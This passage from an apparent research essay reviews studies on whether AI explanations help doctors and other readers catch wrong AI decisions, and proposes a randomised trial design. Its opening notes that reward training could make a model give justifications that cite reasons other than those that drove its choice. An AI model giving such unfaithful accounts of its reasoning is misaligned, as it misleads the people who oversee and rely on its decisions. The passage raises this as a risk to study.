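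Training on the experts' expected reasons could also make justifications less faithful, because the model would earn the reward by citing the second man's haemorrhage even if it had chosen his treatment because of the consultant's remark. Cheah and colleagues make a similar objection to rewarding explanations that persuade an outside judge of the correct answer.

### Do readers catch more wrong decisions?

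The counselling studies used blood sugar as a criterion outside the text. For a model's justifications, a good outside criterion is whether they help readers catch wrong decisions. An evaluator could randomly assign doctors to see the model's decision alone, with the model's reasons, or with generic reasons of the same length. Some of the decisions would be wrong, and the evaluator would count how many of those the doctors rejected. The evaluator would also count how many right decisions they accepted, because doctors could catch every error by rejecting everything.

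Several studies have measured this for AI explanations in general, with mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were wrong 40% of the time. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones, while people who also saw the model's reasons corrected 47.5%. On visual puzzles, the group with written reasons corrected 16.2%, the lowest share of any group, though chance could explain the differences between groups. Reasons may help more when readers can check each step in the text.

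In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on AI mostly in trials where the AI was wrong.

The most relevant medical study is a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step reasons from GPT-4 with brief answers that gave little or no explanation or only paraphrased the case. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons were 7.2 percentage points more accurate. The researchers conclude that the reasons helped radiologists spot errors, but radiologists followed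 wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons (30%) as with brief answers (25% to 31%). GPT-4's own diagnoses were also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, although the radiologists' improvement remained after adjustment for this.

Doctors can also reject bad advice without using the explanations that come with it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated simulated patients with help from a fictitious AI system. The doctors stopped 83% of its unsafe recommendations and 29% of its safe ones. Eye tracking, which worked for half of them, showed that they didn't look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. Without a group that saw no explanations, an evaluator might have credited the explanations when the doctors were relying on their own knowledge.

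None of these studies compared case-specific reasons with generic ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives some reason to expect case-specific ones to help. Participants saw explanations of how particular pieces of evidence supported the AI's verdict on a factual claim, and these explanations didn't make them rely more on wrong verdicts. But *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers noticed omissions in a model's reasoning less often than contradictions or invented facts. A generic justification's main fault is that it omits a case-specific reason, so readers may not notice the fault.

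Asking readers which justifications they find most helpful can't replace this test. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. The most popular format began with an explicit plan, but readers located only 57.1% of its errors and saw errors in 19.2% of its correct versions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5% of the errors and saw errors in 7.7% of the correct versions.

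A trial comparing specific with generic reasons would need to be fairly large. Suppose doctors catch 40% of wrong decisions with generic reasons and 50% with specific ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each group would need about 385 judgments of wrong decisions if the judgments were independent. But judgments by the same doctor are related, as are cases in the same set. If each doctor saw ten wrong decisions and the correlation between judgments by the same doctor was 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and each group would need about 74 doctors. The LSAT experiment had 20 people per group, each of whom saw four wrong answers.
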